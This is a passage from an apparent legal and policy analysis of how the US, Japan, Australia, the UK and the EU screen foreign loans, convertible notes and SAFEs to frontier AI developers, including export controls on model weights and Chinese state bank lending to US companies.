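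The regulation illustrates these factors with a foreign company that buys ordinary shares and convertible debt in an American company. The debt converts only after an event whose timing the investor does not control, and the number of shares the investor will receive is not yet known. For now, CFIUS considers only the ordinary shares. It may consider the debt when conversion becomes imminent.

In a second version, the investor can convert at any time after six months and would receive half of the American company. In that case, CFIUS may consider those future rights straight away.

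The $2 billion note from the previous section looks more like the first version, so CFIUS would probably ignore the future stake at signing. If the parties changed the note to let the holder convert it at will after six months into a fixed 22% stake, CFIUS would have good reason to consider that stake immediately.

When nobody knows how large a stake a convertible note will give its holder, it is reasonable for CFIUS not to review that stake yet. But the holder gets the largest stake when the developer is doing badly, so CFIUS may postpone its review until the developer urgently needs the investment that triggers conversion.

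When an investor also lends to the developer, it is harder to tell who controls conversion of the investor's note. The investor might be able to refuse a waiver on the loan, which could force the developer to raise money and so trigger conversion. CFIUS could take this into account, since the three factors are not an exhaustive list. CFIUS also counts any rights that the note gives immediately, such as an observer's seat on the board.

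### When the filing is due

Parties to some deals must file with CFIUS at least 30 days before the completion date. eCFR's *Completion date* defines this as the earliest date on which the investor receives any ownership interest, "including a contingent equity interest", or on which rights change in a way that could make the deal a covered transaction.

In May 2023 CFIUS published guidance on investors who receive shares first and rights later. In its example, an investor buys 25% of a company on 1 July, but the parties postpone the investor's control rights until after the CFIUS review. The completion date is still 1 July, so if filing is mandatory, the parties must file by 1 June. Before the guidance, some parties had hoped to pay at once and file later, as long as the investor had no sensitive rights in the meantime.

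It is less clear how this applies to a standalone convertible note or a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), under which an investor pays now and receives shares in a later fundraising. Unlike a convertible note, a SAFE is not a loan and usually has no interest or repayment date.

The Treasury Department wrote in 2020 that buying a contingent equity interest is not by itself a covered transaction if the investor gets no control and none of the three rights. If the investor gains control or any of those rights later, any mandatory filing is due 30 days before that happens. But if CFIUS treated the purchase and the later rights as one deal, the completion date, as defined, would be that of the original purchase.

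Suppose a foreign fund buys a developer's SAFE on 1 March 2027, and the SAFE converts into shares with a board seat on 1 December. If filing is mandatory, the deadline under the 2020 explanation is 1 November. If CFIUS instead applied its 2023 reasoning to the SAFE, the deadline would be 30 January, before the fund paid.

The 2020 explanation is the more natural reading if the fund has no agreed governance rights when it buys the SAFE, because a SAFE alone is not covered. It is less persuasive if the parties agreed on the board seat in March and postponed it. The penalty for missing a mandatory filing can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater, so cautious investors have a strong reason to file early.

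### Are AI developers critical-technology businesses?

Whether a developer works with critical technologies affects both what CFIUS can review and whether the parties must file. Outside a few categories, filing is voluntary. Since October 2020, the main mandatory category has covered deals in which the American company makes or develops a critical technology that it would need a US licence to export to the foreign investor. The parties must file even if the investor won't receive the technology, but only if the deal gives the investor control or one of the three rights.

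CFIUS uses a definition of critical technologies that depends largely on export controls, and does not draw up its own list. The definition includes items that the Commerce Department controls for reasons of regional stability, and "emerging and foundational technologies" controlled under a 2018 export law.

For almost two years, the most advanced models appeared to be on the list of critical technologies. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a control, ECCN 4E091, on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the control excluded published weights, and the department did not believe any existing model yet met the criteria. The department placed the licence requirement among its regional stability controls, so a model that later passed the threshold would have counted as a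 critical technology.

In May 2025 the department announced that it would not enforce the rule, but left it in the regulations. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the control was still there in July 2026. During this period, a developer's lawyers had to decide whether the company legally needed an export licence, even though the government had said it would not demand one.

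That question is now mostly moot. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The department can still revise the rule and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

#### The letters to Anthropic

In 2026 the government extended export controls to AI models through letters to one company, Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter of 12 June, which imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that covered even the company's own foreign employees. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign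 staff, as well as a list of other organisations and their foreign staff.

It is uncertain whether the first letter made the two models critical technologies. The best argument that it did is based on the letter's reported legal basis. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter relied on the part of the 2018 export law that permits temporary controls on emerging and foundational technologies. The CFIUS definition of critical technologies includes technologies controlled under that law.

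But the Treasury Department described these as technologies that the Commerce Department identifies through a separate rulemaking, and a private letter is not a rulemaking. The export law also calls for several agencies to help identify them. A senior Commerce official told Congress that the controls on Anthropic had no interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). Harvard Law Review places the letter under Part 744 of the export rules, which mainly restricts particular uses and users. That suggests the government restricted who could receive the models without adding them to a list of controlled technologies.

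If the letter did make them critical technologies, even an investor from a friendly country such as Japan would have had to file before gaining control or any of the three rights, because Anthropic needed a licence for almost every foreign recipient. An ordinary loan would still have needed no filing.

The letter is unlikely to have that effect today, at least for Fable, which became available again on 1 July with additional safeguards. Accounts of Mythos differ. The National Law Review article said in July that Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, whereas Modern Action's *US Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* reported that the government had lifted the controls on both models.

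#### The position in December 2026

Since the November rule took effect, training a frontier model probably does not by itself make a developer a critical-technology business. A developer could still qualify through other work, such as designing advanced chips subject to export controls.

A frontier AI developer could also be a TID business because of its users' data. The main threshold is sensitive data, such as health information, on more than a million identifiable people in the past year. The developer of a popular chatbot very likely meets it, since people ask chatbots about their illnesses. CFIUS could then review a small foreign investment in the developer that came with a board seat.

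However, a developer's model weights would not become a critical technology just because the developer qualifies through personal data. The definition of technical information covers information needed to develop or produce a critical technology, plus certain information about critical infrastructure. If weights fall into neither category, a small foreign shareholder could gain access to them without triggering a review on that ground, even though the system is meant to protect sensitive technology.

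A developer that counts as a TID business only because of its data also falls outside the mandatory filing rule for critical technologies. Filing is still mandatory when an investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in any TID business and a single foreign government holds at least 49% of the investor, unless that government is on the exempt list. If a lender about to take over such a developer falls outside both rules, as a private foreign fund could, it does not have to tell CFIUS, though CFIUS could review the takeover on its own initiative.

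### Why ordinary loans are exempt

Most loans never give the lender a say in the business, so reviewing every foreign loan would be expensive and find few threats. CFIUS handled only 347 covered transactions in 2025, according to National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*. Foreign banks take part in far more American loans than that.

The exemption also lets companies borrow quickly. A company that needs a credit line next week cannot easily wait for a review, even if approval is almost certain. If review delays led foreign banks to leave the market, American borrowers would have fewer alternatives when another lender made demands, which could give the remaining lenders more power.

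These are good reasons not to review every loan. They are weaker for a large loan to a frontier AI developer from a lender backed by a foreign state, because such loans are rare and the possible harm is greater. At signing, the American rule treats these loans like any other.

### Does the review come too late?

The main objection is that CFIUS cannot accept a filing on an ordinary loan until the borrower is in trouble. By then the lender may have read the borrower's financial reports for years and influenced several waivers. The government also has less time to decide, and refusing the lender could push the developer into bankruptcy.

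The timetable makes this worse. CFIUS takes up to 30 days to assess a short-form filing, called a declaration, and may then ask for a full notice, as it did for 26% of declarations in 2025. A full notice allows another 105 days: 45 for a review, 45 for an investigation and 15 for a decision by the president.

The developer in the cash-floor example had about four months of cash left when it breached its covenant. If it spent three weeks negotiating and then went through the whole process, it would run out of money before the president's deadline. Parties sometimes withdraw and refile a notice, which restarts the clock. According to the National Law Review article on the report, they withdrew 61 of the 207 notices they filed in 2025 and refiled 51. Gaps in government funding paused CFIUS deadlines three times that year.

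Most cases move faster than this. CFIUS cleared 67% of transactions within the 30-day assessment or the first 45-day review, excluding paused days. A contested takeover of a major AI developer would probably take longer.

In 2020, a commenter asked the Treasury Department to exempt lenders from mandatory filing after a default, and it refused. A lender typically has to do something before it owns the borrower's assets, such as transfer the shares into its own name, so it can file first. Lenders also usually try to resolve the default with the borrower, which typically takes longer than the 30 days' notice required. If they can't file on time because of the default, CFIUS will consider the circumstances when it decides on a penalty.

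CFIUS can also act after the lender has taken control. Its power to call in a covered transaction for review never expires, according to Mondaq's *Observations On The CFIUS Known Investor Program*. Of the deals notified to CFIUS in 2025, the president prohibited two and ordered the buyers to sell, according to the National Law Review article on that year's report. A lender that took control of an AI developer without notifying CFIUS would therefore risk being ordered to sell it.

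This rule deals well with the risk that a foreign lender will seize a company before the government can stop it, but less well with the lender's influence before that point. The power that never expires applies only to covered transactions, and a waiver on ordinary terms usually is not one. Even a successful order to sell cannot erase what the lender has learned or restart a project that the developer cancelled to get its waiver.

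The rule also prevents parties from settling early whether a foreign lender could take a developer's shares after a default, because they cannot file when they sign the loan. Letting them file voluntarily at that stage would help careful lenders, but a lender that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have no reason to do so.

### The Known Investor programme

The main CFIUS reform under way in 2026 is the Known Investor programme, a faster route for trusted investors. Frequent foreign investors can use it to give CFIUS information about themselves before they propose a particular deal. *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the programme is expected to launch in 2027.

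To qualify under the proposed criteria, an investor must have notified CFIUS of at least three covered transactions in the past three years and expect to submit another within a year. Mondaq's *CFIUS Takes Steps To Implement A Known Investor Program* (2026) explains that the investor also cannot come from a country on an adversary list that includes China and Russia. A foreign bank that only makes ordinary loans would struggle to qualify, because those loans are not covered transactions.

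The programme will not bring more loans under review either. The Treasury Department's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* states that the programme does not change which transactions the committee can examine. FindLaw gives the lending rule as it stood in January 2025, and no later amendment had been found by December 2026.

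## Japan's test for large loans, and the rules of Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Japan screens some foreign loans when they are made, whereas CFIUS normally waits until a default is near. The Japanese test compares what a company owes the lender with everything it owes, so it comes close to measuring dependence on that lender as a percentage. Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union have no such test, but their rules can still cover some lenders based on the security they hold or their influence over the company's decisions.

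### Japan counts the borrower's debts

Japan screens foreign investment mainly under the *Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (1949), available in English from UNCTAD. The law calls the foreign deals it covers "inward direct investment". These include share purchases, as well as a foreign investor's loan to a company based in Japan if the loan runs for more than a year and is large enough.

Cabinet of Japan's *Cabinet Order on Inward Direct Investment, etc* (1980) explains what "large enough" means. The loan must pass two tests:

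- **Amount:** after the new loan, the company owes the lender more than ¥100 million, which is less than $1 million.
- **Share of debt:** the lender's loans, together with any privately placed bonds it holds, come to more than half of the company's total liabilities.

The ¥100 million figure comes from a more detailed set of rules, UNCTAD's *Order on Inward Direct Investment*. Under the order, the lender generally calculates the company's liabilities by adding the new loan to the total on the last year-end balance sheet. That total includes unpaid bills and many leases as well as loans, so a company that owes its suppliers a lot can borrow more from one foreign lender before the test applies.

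Splitting the loan among related foreign companies doesn't avoid the test. The Cabinet Order also counts loans made and bonds held by companies linked to the lender by shareholdings of 50% or more, and by companies where the lender's directors hold most of the board seats. If the lender is a government body, loans from other bodies of the same government count too.

Once a loan meets both tests, the law treats it much like a purchase of shares. If the borrower works in a designated sensitive sector, the lender must notify the government and wait before it lends. In other sectors, the lender usually only has to report the loan afterwards.

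### A loan just below the line and one just above

Suppose a Japanese AI company owed ¥30 billion in total at the end of its last business year. A foreign technology company that has never lent to it offers a three-year loan.

| New loan | Borrower's liabilities with the loan | Lender's share | Does the loan count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ¥29 billion | ¥59 billion | 49.2% | No |
| ¥30 billion | ¥60 billion | 50% | No |
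| ¥31 billion | ¥61 billion | 50.8% | Yes |

A new lender therefore exceeds the threshold only if it lends more than the company's total debt at the end of the previous year. That threshold is very high for a large, indebted company.

An existing lender can meet the test with a smaller new loan, because its earlier loans count toward its share. If the technology company had already lent ¥10 billion of the original ¥30 billion, a new loan of ¥10 billion would bring its share to exactly half (¥20 billion of ¥40 billion), and any larger loan would meet the test. In general, the new loan must exceed the year-end liabilities minus twice the amount the lender had already lent.

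### What the Japanese test misses

The biggest gap is the list of exempt lenders. Banks are exempt when they lend as part of their business, and so are insurers, trust companies, securities firms and companies whose main business is making loans. A private credit fund could well fall into the last group. The exemption depends on the lender's type of business, and the Cabinet Order's list does not exclude lenders owned by a foreign state.

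The test is more likely to apply to a technology company, a sovereign wealth fund or a supplier. A chip maker that lends customers money to buy its chips can't claim the exemption for specialist lenders, because the Cabinet Order excludes from that exemption loans that a seller of goods makes alongside its sales. This exclusion is useful for AI, where suppliers often help finance their customers.

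The 50% threshold is also a rough measure of a lender's power. In the cash-floor example, one lender holds 60% of a $3 billion loan, or $1.8 billion. If the borrower were Japanese, the whole loan might count towards its liabilities. With another $600 million of bills, leases and other debts, those liabilities would total $3.6 billion. The lender's share would be exactly half, so the test wouldn't cover the loan. The lender could still decide alone whether to demand repayment, because the other $600 million carries no vote on the loan.

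The foreign lender's share can also change after signing. If the company that borrowed ¥29 billion later repays ¥10 billion to its other creditors, that share rises from 49% to 59%. The increase alone would not trigger the test, because the test applies when a lender makes a loan.

The test also catches loans that pose little danger. If a start-up with debts of ¥50 million borrows ¥110 million from a foreign business partner, 69% of its liabilities are owed to one lender and the loan meets the test, even if it contains no covenants. The test does not depend on what the contract lets the lender do, which is the main thing CFIUS considers.

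One clear advantage of a share-of-debt test, though, is that the borrower and lender can calculate the result before they sign, and officials can examine the loan while the company still has time to find another lender. If Japan applied the test to banks and funds, it would probably have to review many more loans, but few of them would be to AI developers.

A foreign investor's purchase of privately placed bonds also counts as inward direct investment if the bonds run for more than a year and meet similar tests of amount and share of debt. A convertible note issued as a bond could therefore need screening as debt before anyone knows how many shares it will become. When the holder converts it, the rules on buying shares apply.

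### Japan's 2026 reform

On 5 June 2026 Japan promulgated Act No. 30, which amends the screening law, and on 29 June it formed a cross-ministry review body, the Japan Foreign Investment Commission. Debevoise's *Japan Expands Investment Screening Regime, Forms CFIUS-Like Investment Screening Panel* (2026) describes the changes as part of Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's plan for a Japanese version of CFIUS. The provisions on consultation between ministries took effect immediately, and the rest will take effect before 5 June 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *New FDI Regulations in Japan and Interagency Oversight Akin to US CFIUS* (2026).

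The reform mostly concerns ownership. It will cover some indirect deals, such as a purchase of at least 50% of the votes in a foreign company that holds a stake in a Japanese one. Baker McKenzie's *Japan major amendments to FEFTA's FDI provisions promulgated* (2026) adds that officials will be able to ask for detailed reports on deals that needed no prior notification, and to recommend or order divestment if a national security concern arises.

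That last power could matter for a loan outside the designated sectors, but it suits shares better than debt. A shareholder can sell its shares without costing the company anything, but a lender that has to get out of a loan must either find a buyer for it or demand repayment, which could ruin a borrower already short of cash.

*The Act Partially Amending the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (Japan's Ministry of Finance, 2026) lists five aims for the reform, none of which mentions loans. One aim is to deal with investment inside Japan by parties that "high-risk foreign persons" control or strongly influence. Depending on the detailed rules, this might cover a Japanese company that lends on behalf of a foreign state.

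The loan test is old, and the English text of the Cabinet Order is out of date. It still shows a 10% threshold for shares in listed companies, which Japan cut to 1% in 2020. A lender whose loan is close to the test's threshold would need to check the current Japanese wording.

### Australia starts from the lender's security

Under Australian law, a foreign person may need approval to acquire an interest in Australian shares, assets or land, and a lender can acquire such an interest simply by taking security. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the law treats the lender as acquiring the interest when the parties sign the agreement, even if the lender is unlikely ever to own anything. Suitable conditions in the agreement can change that timing.

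Since 2015, Australia's "moneylending exemption" has spared foreign banks from seeking approval for most of the routine secured loans that would otherwise need it. The draft exemption, as described by Conventus Law (2015), covered an interest that a lender held solely as security for a moneylending agreement, or acquired by enforcing that security. A foreign lender could therefore take over pledged shares after a default without the approval that an ordinary buyer might need, whereas CFIUS can intervene at that point.

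The exemption depends heavily on what counts as a moneylending agreement. Under the legal definition quoted in Bright Law's *Foreign investment in Australia and foreign financial services providers*, the lender must make the agreement in good faith, on ordinary commercial terms and in the ordinary course of a lending business, and the agreement can't deal with matters unrelated to that business. A lender that demanded a developer's model weights, or a say in its research, would struggle to meet this definition. A spending limit would be much easier to defend, because many commercial loans contain one.

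Australia's rules are less likely to cover an unsecured loan. The lender acquires no interest in the borrower's shares or assets, so the loan may not need approval, even if its covenants tightly restrict the company. The cash floor in the earlier example would give the lender the same power with or without collateral.

#### State-linked lenders

The exemption is narrower for foreign government investors. Conventus Law reports that the 2015 rules raised the minimum state shareholding for this category from 15% to 20%. A commercial lender could therefore be a foreign government investor even if private shareholders own most of it.

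Allens' *8 Exemptions* explains that a state-linked lender that enforces its security can hold the assets it takes for six months without approval if it isn't an authorised deposit-taking institution (in effect, a bank licensed in Australia). After that, it needs approval unless it is making a genuine attempt to sell them. The initial period is longer for licensed banks.

The sale requirement prevents permanent ownership better than it prevents temporary control. Deciding how to sell the asset counts as a genuine attempt to sell it, so a sale could take far longer than six months. A lender that held most of an AI developer's shares for even six months might be able to replace the developer's directors or obtain its research plans.

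#### National security businesses

Australia tightened its rules on 1 January 2021, but lawyers describe the effect on lenders differently. McInnes Wilson's *Lenders Beware* reports that the moneylending exemption no longer applies to the assets or shares of a national security business, so a foreign lender needs approval before it takes security over them. Bright Law says that foreign lenders must notify the authorities before taking security over certain sensitive assets.

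Allens' *FIRB reforms moneylending exemption survives largely intact* (2020) is more reassuring for lenders, reporting that the exemption still largely applies to national security businesses. Allens had lobbied against the change for a lenders' association, arguing that the government had no reason to worry about ordinary loan security or customary enforcement, such as appointing a receiver to run or sell the business. Allens reports that the government accepted these points.

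The difference between the two readings matters most when a loan is signed. If McInnes Wilson is right, Australia could examine a foreign lender before the lender received any security over a sensitive developer, which is earlier than CFIUS can. Under Allens' reading, an ordinary secured loan would often go ahead without review. Allens' reading follows the drafting closely, but the firm had also argued for this outcome. A foreign lender would be wise to ask for approval, or at least for confirmation that it doesn't need approval.

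Neither reading helps unless the borrower is a national security business. That category is based on links to critical infrastructure, telecommunications, defence and intelligence. Training a powerful AI model does not automatically put a company in it, but selling the model to the armed forces might.

#### The 2022 change and convertible notes

Australia later widened the exemption. Hall & Wilcox's *FIRB rule changes relating to moneylending agreements and unlisted land entities* describes an amendment, apparently the one made in 2022, that lets lenders use newly created companies for moneylending. It also lets a lender's subsidiary or parent company acquire the interest when the lender enforces its security. This suits large loans, for which lenders often set up a separate company to hold the collateral. It also means the company that ends up with the borrower's shares may not be the one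 that signed the loan.

Australia treats convertible notes less generously than ordinary loans. The Australian Government's *Guidance Note 2 Key Concepts* (2025) separately covers interests acquired through agreements and options. A foreign investor may need approval years before it converts a note, because a right to obtain shares can count as an interest as soon as the parties sign, and the law considers potential votes as well as existing ones. The moneylending exemption is unlikely to help, because a holder who can turn a note into shares has more than an interest held solely as security.

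This is awkward for the $2 billion note discussed earlier, because nobody knows at signing how large the holder's stake will be. The Australian approach still gives the parties a reason to consider that stake straight away, or to make conversion conditional on approval.

### The United Kingdom looks for influence

Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers must get approval in advance for certain stakes in companies that work in sensitive areas, and the government can "call in" a wider range of deals. The Act covers British investors as well as foreign ones.

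The UK government's *Check if you need to tell the government about an acquisition* lists 17 sensitive areas. An investor must get approval when its shares or votes in a company working in one of these areas rise above 25%, rise above 50% or reach 75%, or when it gains enough votes to pass or block any type of company resolution. According to *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 revisited*, an article by the law firm Slaughter and May, an acquisition made without this approval is void, and the investor risks a fine and criminal prosecution.

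The UK government's power to call in deals extends to much smaller shareholdings. It covers deals that give someone material influence over a company's policy, or control over sensitive assets such as land or intellectual property. Herbert Smith Freehills' *What the National Security and Investment Act means for investors* notes that material influence can exist below a 15% shareholding. The government normally has up to five years after a deal to call it in.

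The Act does not define material influence, so lawyers turn to guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority, which uses the same standard in merger cases, including cases about AI partnerships. Under that guidance, a loan can create material influence, for example if the lender could threaten to withdraw it unless the company follows a particular policy. The 60% lender in the cash-floor example could do something very similar.

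#### The official view of loans

The UK government said in its November 2021 statement on the call-in power that loans, conditional acquisitions, futures and options were unlikely to threaten national security, so it did not expect to call them in (quoted in Taylor Wessing, 2023). Taylor Wessing adds that a loan on standard market terms is unlikely to cause difficulty, but that unusual provisions giving the lender material influence might.

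Slides from the Financial Markets Law Committee (FMLC, 2024) still quoted the official view of loans in January 2024, alongside the question of whether a loan agreement could give lenders material influence. The official view is compatible with that possibility, because it describes how the government expects to use its power over loans in general and leaves it free to call in an unusual one.

This gives the UK an option that the US largely lacks. A minister worried about a foreign lender's influence over an AI developer could act without waiting for a default or showing that the loan resembled equity. But the minister would first have to learn that the loan existed, and lenders have little reason to report a loan voluntarily when official guidance suggests that nobody will object.

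#### Shares held as security

A lender that takes shares as security doesn't usually count as their owner for voting purposes. Under *Schedule 1 Trigger events* (2021), part of the Act, the rights attached to the shares still belong to the borrower's side in two situations:

- The lender can use the rights only as the person who provided the shares instructs.
- The lender holds the shares as part of its normal lending business and can use the rights only in that person's interests.

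In both cases the lender may also use the rights to preserve the value of its security or to realise it, without changing who is treated as holding them. This leaves some room for influence, because a lender could argue that voting against an expensive training run preserves the value of its collateral.

Under Scots law, lenders have traditionally taken security over shares by having the shares transferred into their names. A lender may therefore cross the 25% shareholding threshold even though the borrower keeps control of the votes.

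The schedule also covers rights that someone can use only in certain circumstances, such as a right to vote pledged shares after a default. These rights count once the circumstances arise, or earlier if the holder controls whether they arise. A lender's default rights would normally not count until the borrower defaults, but they might count from the start if the contract lets the lender declare a default whenever it likes.

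A convertible note gives its holder no shares or votes before conversion, so signing one would not normally require government approval. If the holder could convert at will, the rule on rights within its control would strengthen the case for counting those shares and votes before conversion. The government could also call in the note for review if it gave the holder material influence, for example through a veto over major decisions.

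Lenders face the most trouble when they enforce their loans. A lender needs approval before it takes more than 25% of the shares in a sensitive company. Oliver (2022), writing for the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, warns that notification will inevitably delay enforcement where there is a national security risk. A full review can take 105 working days, or about five months, which is longer than the developer's cash would last in the cash-floor example.

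The UK government's official market guidance, *National Security and Investment* (2023), states that the vast majority of businesses will never have to deal with the regime. This is less reassuring for lenders to frontier AI developers than for lenders in general, because such lenders are not typical.

#### Which AI companies count

AI is one of the sensitive areas, but its legal definition is narrow. The original 2021 regulations covered companies that research or develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics or for cyber security. A developer of general-purpose models would probably qualify, because its models can do at least some of these things and developers now build cyber security tools. Its lawyers might still dispute what the models are for. The government consulted on revising the sensitive areas in 2025, so the wording in force may differ.

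If a company falls outside the definition, the government can still call in for review a deal that gives an investor material influence over it. The definition mainly determines whether the parties must ask for approval in advance.

### The European Union's new regulation

The EU finished rewriting its screening rules in June 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) entered into force on 16 July, but most of it applies only from 17 January 2028. Until then, the weaker 2019 regulation remains in place alongside national laws.

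The new EU regulation requires every member state to have a screening system and sets a minimum range of deals that each must review. The European Commission and other member states can comment on a deal, but the country where the company is based makes the decision. In *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul*, A&O Shearman expects substantial differences between countries to remain.

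#### Is a loan a foreign investment?

The definition of a foreign investment is broad. It includes "an investment of any kind" that meets three conditions:

- It aims to establish or maintain lasting and direct links between the investor and the company.
- The investor provides capital for the company's business in a member state.
- It enables "effective participation in the management or control" of the company.

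The regulation does not mention loans or convertible notes. A long-term loan provides capital and arguably creates a lasting link, so whether the regulation covers it usually depends on effective participation.

The regulation does not separately define control, but its introductory recitals explain what participation means. An investor clearly participates if it has decisive influence, meaning it can determine the company's commercial policy alone or with others. It may also participate if it can "materially impact" the company's policy, behaviour or decisions by other means, including contracts and leverage from supplier relationships.

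An ordinary loan to a healthy company would probably not meet this test. The recitals exclude securities bought purely as a financial investment with no intention of influencing the company, and most lenders would say they have no such intention. A loan that gave its lender a veto over the developer's research budget would be much more likely to qualify, because the veto comes from a contract and clearly affects the company's decisions.

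In *Reform of the EU FDI Screening Regulation*, Boewe discusses a nearly final draft and similarly concludes that participation in control can rest on contracts, board seats or supply relationships. He notes that German practice already takes this approach. However, recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not themselves create obligations. Member states can also set their own voting thresholds. The same contract could therefore expose a lender to screening in one country but not in another.

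A convertible note might count before conversion if it gave its holder a board seat or a veto. A note that gave no influence until conversion would probably not count yet, because the holder could not participate in anything.

#### Influence that appears later

Timing may cause more trouble than the definition. If a deal needed no prior approval, each member state must be able to review it on its own initiative for at least 15 months after completion. States can extend this to five years. For a deal that needed approval and never got it, the minimum is 24 months.

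Suppose a foreign company lends to a European developer in March 2028 on terms that give the lender no real influence. In March 2031 the developer breaches a covenant and accepts a spending limit in return for a waiver. If only the loan counts as an investment, a country with a 15-month time limit on reviews lost the chance to review it after June 2029. Officials would have to argue that the waiver is a new investment, which is difficult if the lender has provided no new money.

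Enforcement is easier to classify, because a lender that takes a controlling block of shares gains effective participation. If the AI company is covered by the regulation, the lender would need approval first. The initial review can last up to 45 days, followed by a longer investigation if necessary. Authorities can decide faster in exceptional cases, and one example in the recitals is avoiding the company's bankruptcy. This could help a developer that only its foreign lender could realistically rescue, although the regulation forbids using the faster route for purely commercial reasons.

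#### Coverage of AI

The EU's rules on AI are more precise than the UK's. Foreign investors need prior approval to invest in a company that researches or develops general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category from the EU's AI Act aimed at the most capable models. They also need it to invest in companies working on systems built on those models, or on general-purpose models suitable for space or defence. New businesses that a foreign investor sets up from scratch are exempt.

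The rules cover a developer's suppliers less completely. The minimum range includes companies that design or make semiconductors, including graphics processors, but it includes cloud computing providers only if their member state has assessed them as critical. A special purpose vehicle that leases chips to a developer may fit neither group, even though its lenders could take those chips away.

Officials do consider financing when they assess an investor under the regulation. The regulation lists "significant funding" as one way a foreign government can control an investor, and it requires member states to notify each other of investments by state-controlled investors in the most sensitive companies. These notifications must describe how the investor is paying for the deal and where the money comes from. A private fund that buys shares in a European developer with a loan from a foreign state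 would therefore attract attention. If the same state lent directly to the developer, officials would first have to decide whether the loan counted as an investment.

### The four regimes compared

In the table, the borrower is an AI developer in the country concerned. The EU row describes the regulation that applies from January 2028, and individual member states may impose stricter rules.

| | Ordinary loan | Loan with governance rights | Convertible before conversion | Enforcement of security |
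| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Japan** | Counts if it runs for over a year, exceeds ¥100 million and takes a non-exempt lender above half of the borrower's liabilities | Same debt test, which ignores the lender's rights under the contract | A privately placed note can count as a bond under similar tests | Rules on buying shares apply if the lender takes shares |
| **Australia** | Usually exempt if secured, though security over a national security business may need approval; an unsecured loan may give the lender no interest to review | Exemption is doubtful if the terms are not ordinary commercial ones | Can count from signing as a right to acquire shares | Usually exempt; state-linked lenders must try to sell or get approval, and national security businesses may need approval earlier |
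| **United Kingdom** | Call-in is possible only if the loan gives material influence or control over assets, and is unlikely | Call-in is possible if the rights give material influence | Usually no mandatory approval; call-in is possible if the holder already has material influence | Mandatory approval if the lender takes over 25% of a company in a sensitive area |
| **European Union** | Not named, and probably outside the definition | Arguably covered if the lender can materially affect the company's decisions | Not named; depends on the influence the holder already has | Covered if the lender gains effective participation; prior approval for developers of the most capable models |

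## Chinese state bank lending and the problem of seeing who lends

Every rule described so far works only if officials know who the lender is, and Chinese state lending shows how hard that can be to find out. The best evidence on this lending comes from AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary, which found that the United States has received more credit from Chinese state-owned lenders than any other country has.

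### How AidData built its dataset

China does not publish detailed records of its commercial lending abroad, so Parks, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing China*, pieced the loans together from other documents. A team of 16 full-time and 126 part-time researchers spent 36 months comparing more than 246,000 sources in over a dozen languages. These included loan agreements, company accounts, stock exchange filings and bond prospectuses. The dataset covers $2.2 trillion that Chinese state lenders and donors provided between 2000 and 2023 for more than 30,000 projects and activities in 217 countries and territories.

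AidData's totals probably understate Chinese lending, because the dataset can't include loans that left no trace. But the totals can overstate what borrowers owe Chinese lenders today, because they count commitments, the amounts lenders agreed to provide. A company may never draw on a credit line, and it may have already repaid a loan from 2005.

### Where the $202 billion went

Parks and colleagues put Chinese state lending to the United States at $201.83 billion over the 24 years. More than half of it went into credit lines and similar facilities for companies:

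| Use of the money | Amount | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit lines and working capital for companies | $112bn | 55% |
| Acquisitions and other investment in existing assets | $45bn | 22% |
| New projects, such as plants and pipelines | $27bn | 13% |
| Aircraft, property and unspecified uses | $13bn | 6% |
| Loans to public bodies, or with public guarantees | $3.6bn | 2% |

(The amounts are rounded, so they don't add up exactly.)

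The companies with credit lines include Amazon, Boeing, Disney, Qualcomm and Tesla. Harvard University also borrowed from Chinese state lenders. The new projects include gas export terminals in Texas and Louisiana and data centres in northern Virginia. Chinese state lenders also financed acquisitions of American technology companies, such as the image sensor maker OmniVision and the gene sequencing company Complete Genomics.

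News coverage tended to merge these categories. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) said that "much of the lending" helped Chinese companies buy stakes in American businesses. In AidData's figures, investment in existing American assets makes up little more than a fifth of the total, and some of that paid for expanding or repairing assets rather than buying them. The buyers weren't all Chinese either. Worldwide, 77% of the acquisitions that Chinese state lenders financed had a buyer whose ultimate owner was Chinese. If the same share applied to all the investment in existing American assets, purchases by Chinese buyers would come to about $35 billion, or 17% of the total.

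A loan that pays for a purchase of shares leads to a change of ownership. If a Chinese company borrows from a Chinese bank to buy an American chip designer, CFIUS can review the purchase, whatever the source of the money. The bank may be hard to identify, but the purchase still involves a foreign buyer, which the law is designed to detect.

When the same bank lends directly to the chip designer, nobody acquires any shares. KTVZ, an Oregon broadcaster, carried a report describing such loans as common corporate practice that would not give Chinese firms a stake in the borrowers or control over them. That is a fair description of a large company's credit line, which the company can usually replace, but it is less reliable for a borrower that has breached a covenant and cannot find another lender. Parks and colleagues say that many of the American loans were made for profit rather than strategic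 advantage, so the $202 billion is a poor measure of Chinese influence over American companies.

A loan to a buyer who isn't Chinese falls between the two cases. Suppose an American investment fund borrows from a Chinese state bank to buy an American robotics company. The buyer and the target are both American, so there may be no foreign acquisition to review. If the fund defaults, the bank may have a claim on the company's shares, but under the American lending rule, CFIUS would normally have to wait until default was near to review the loan.

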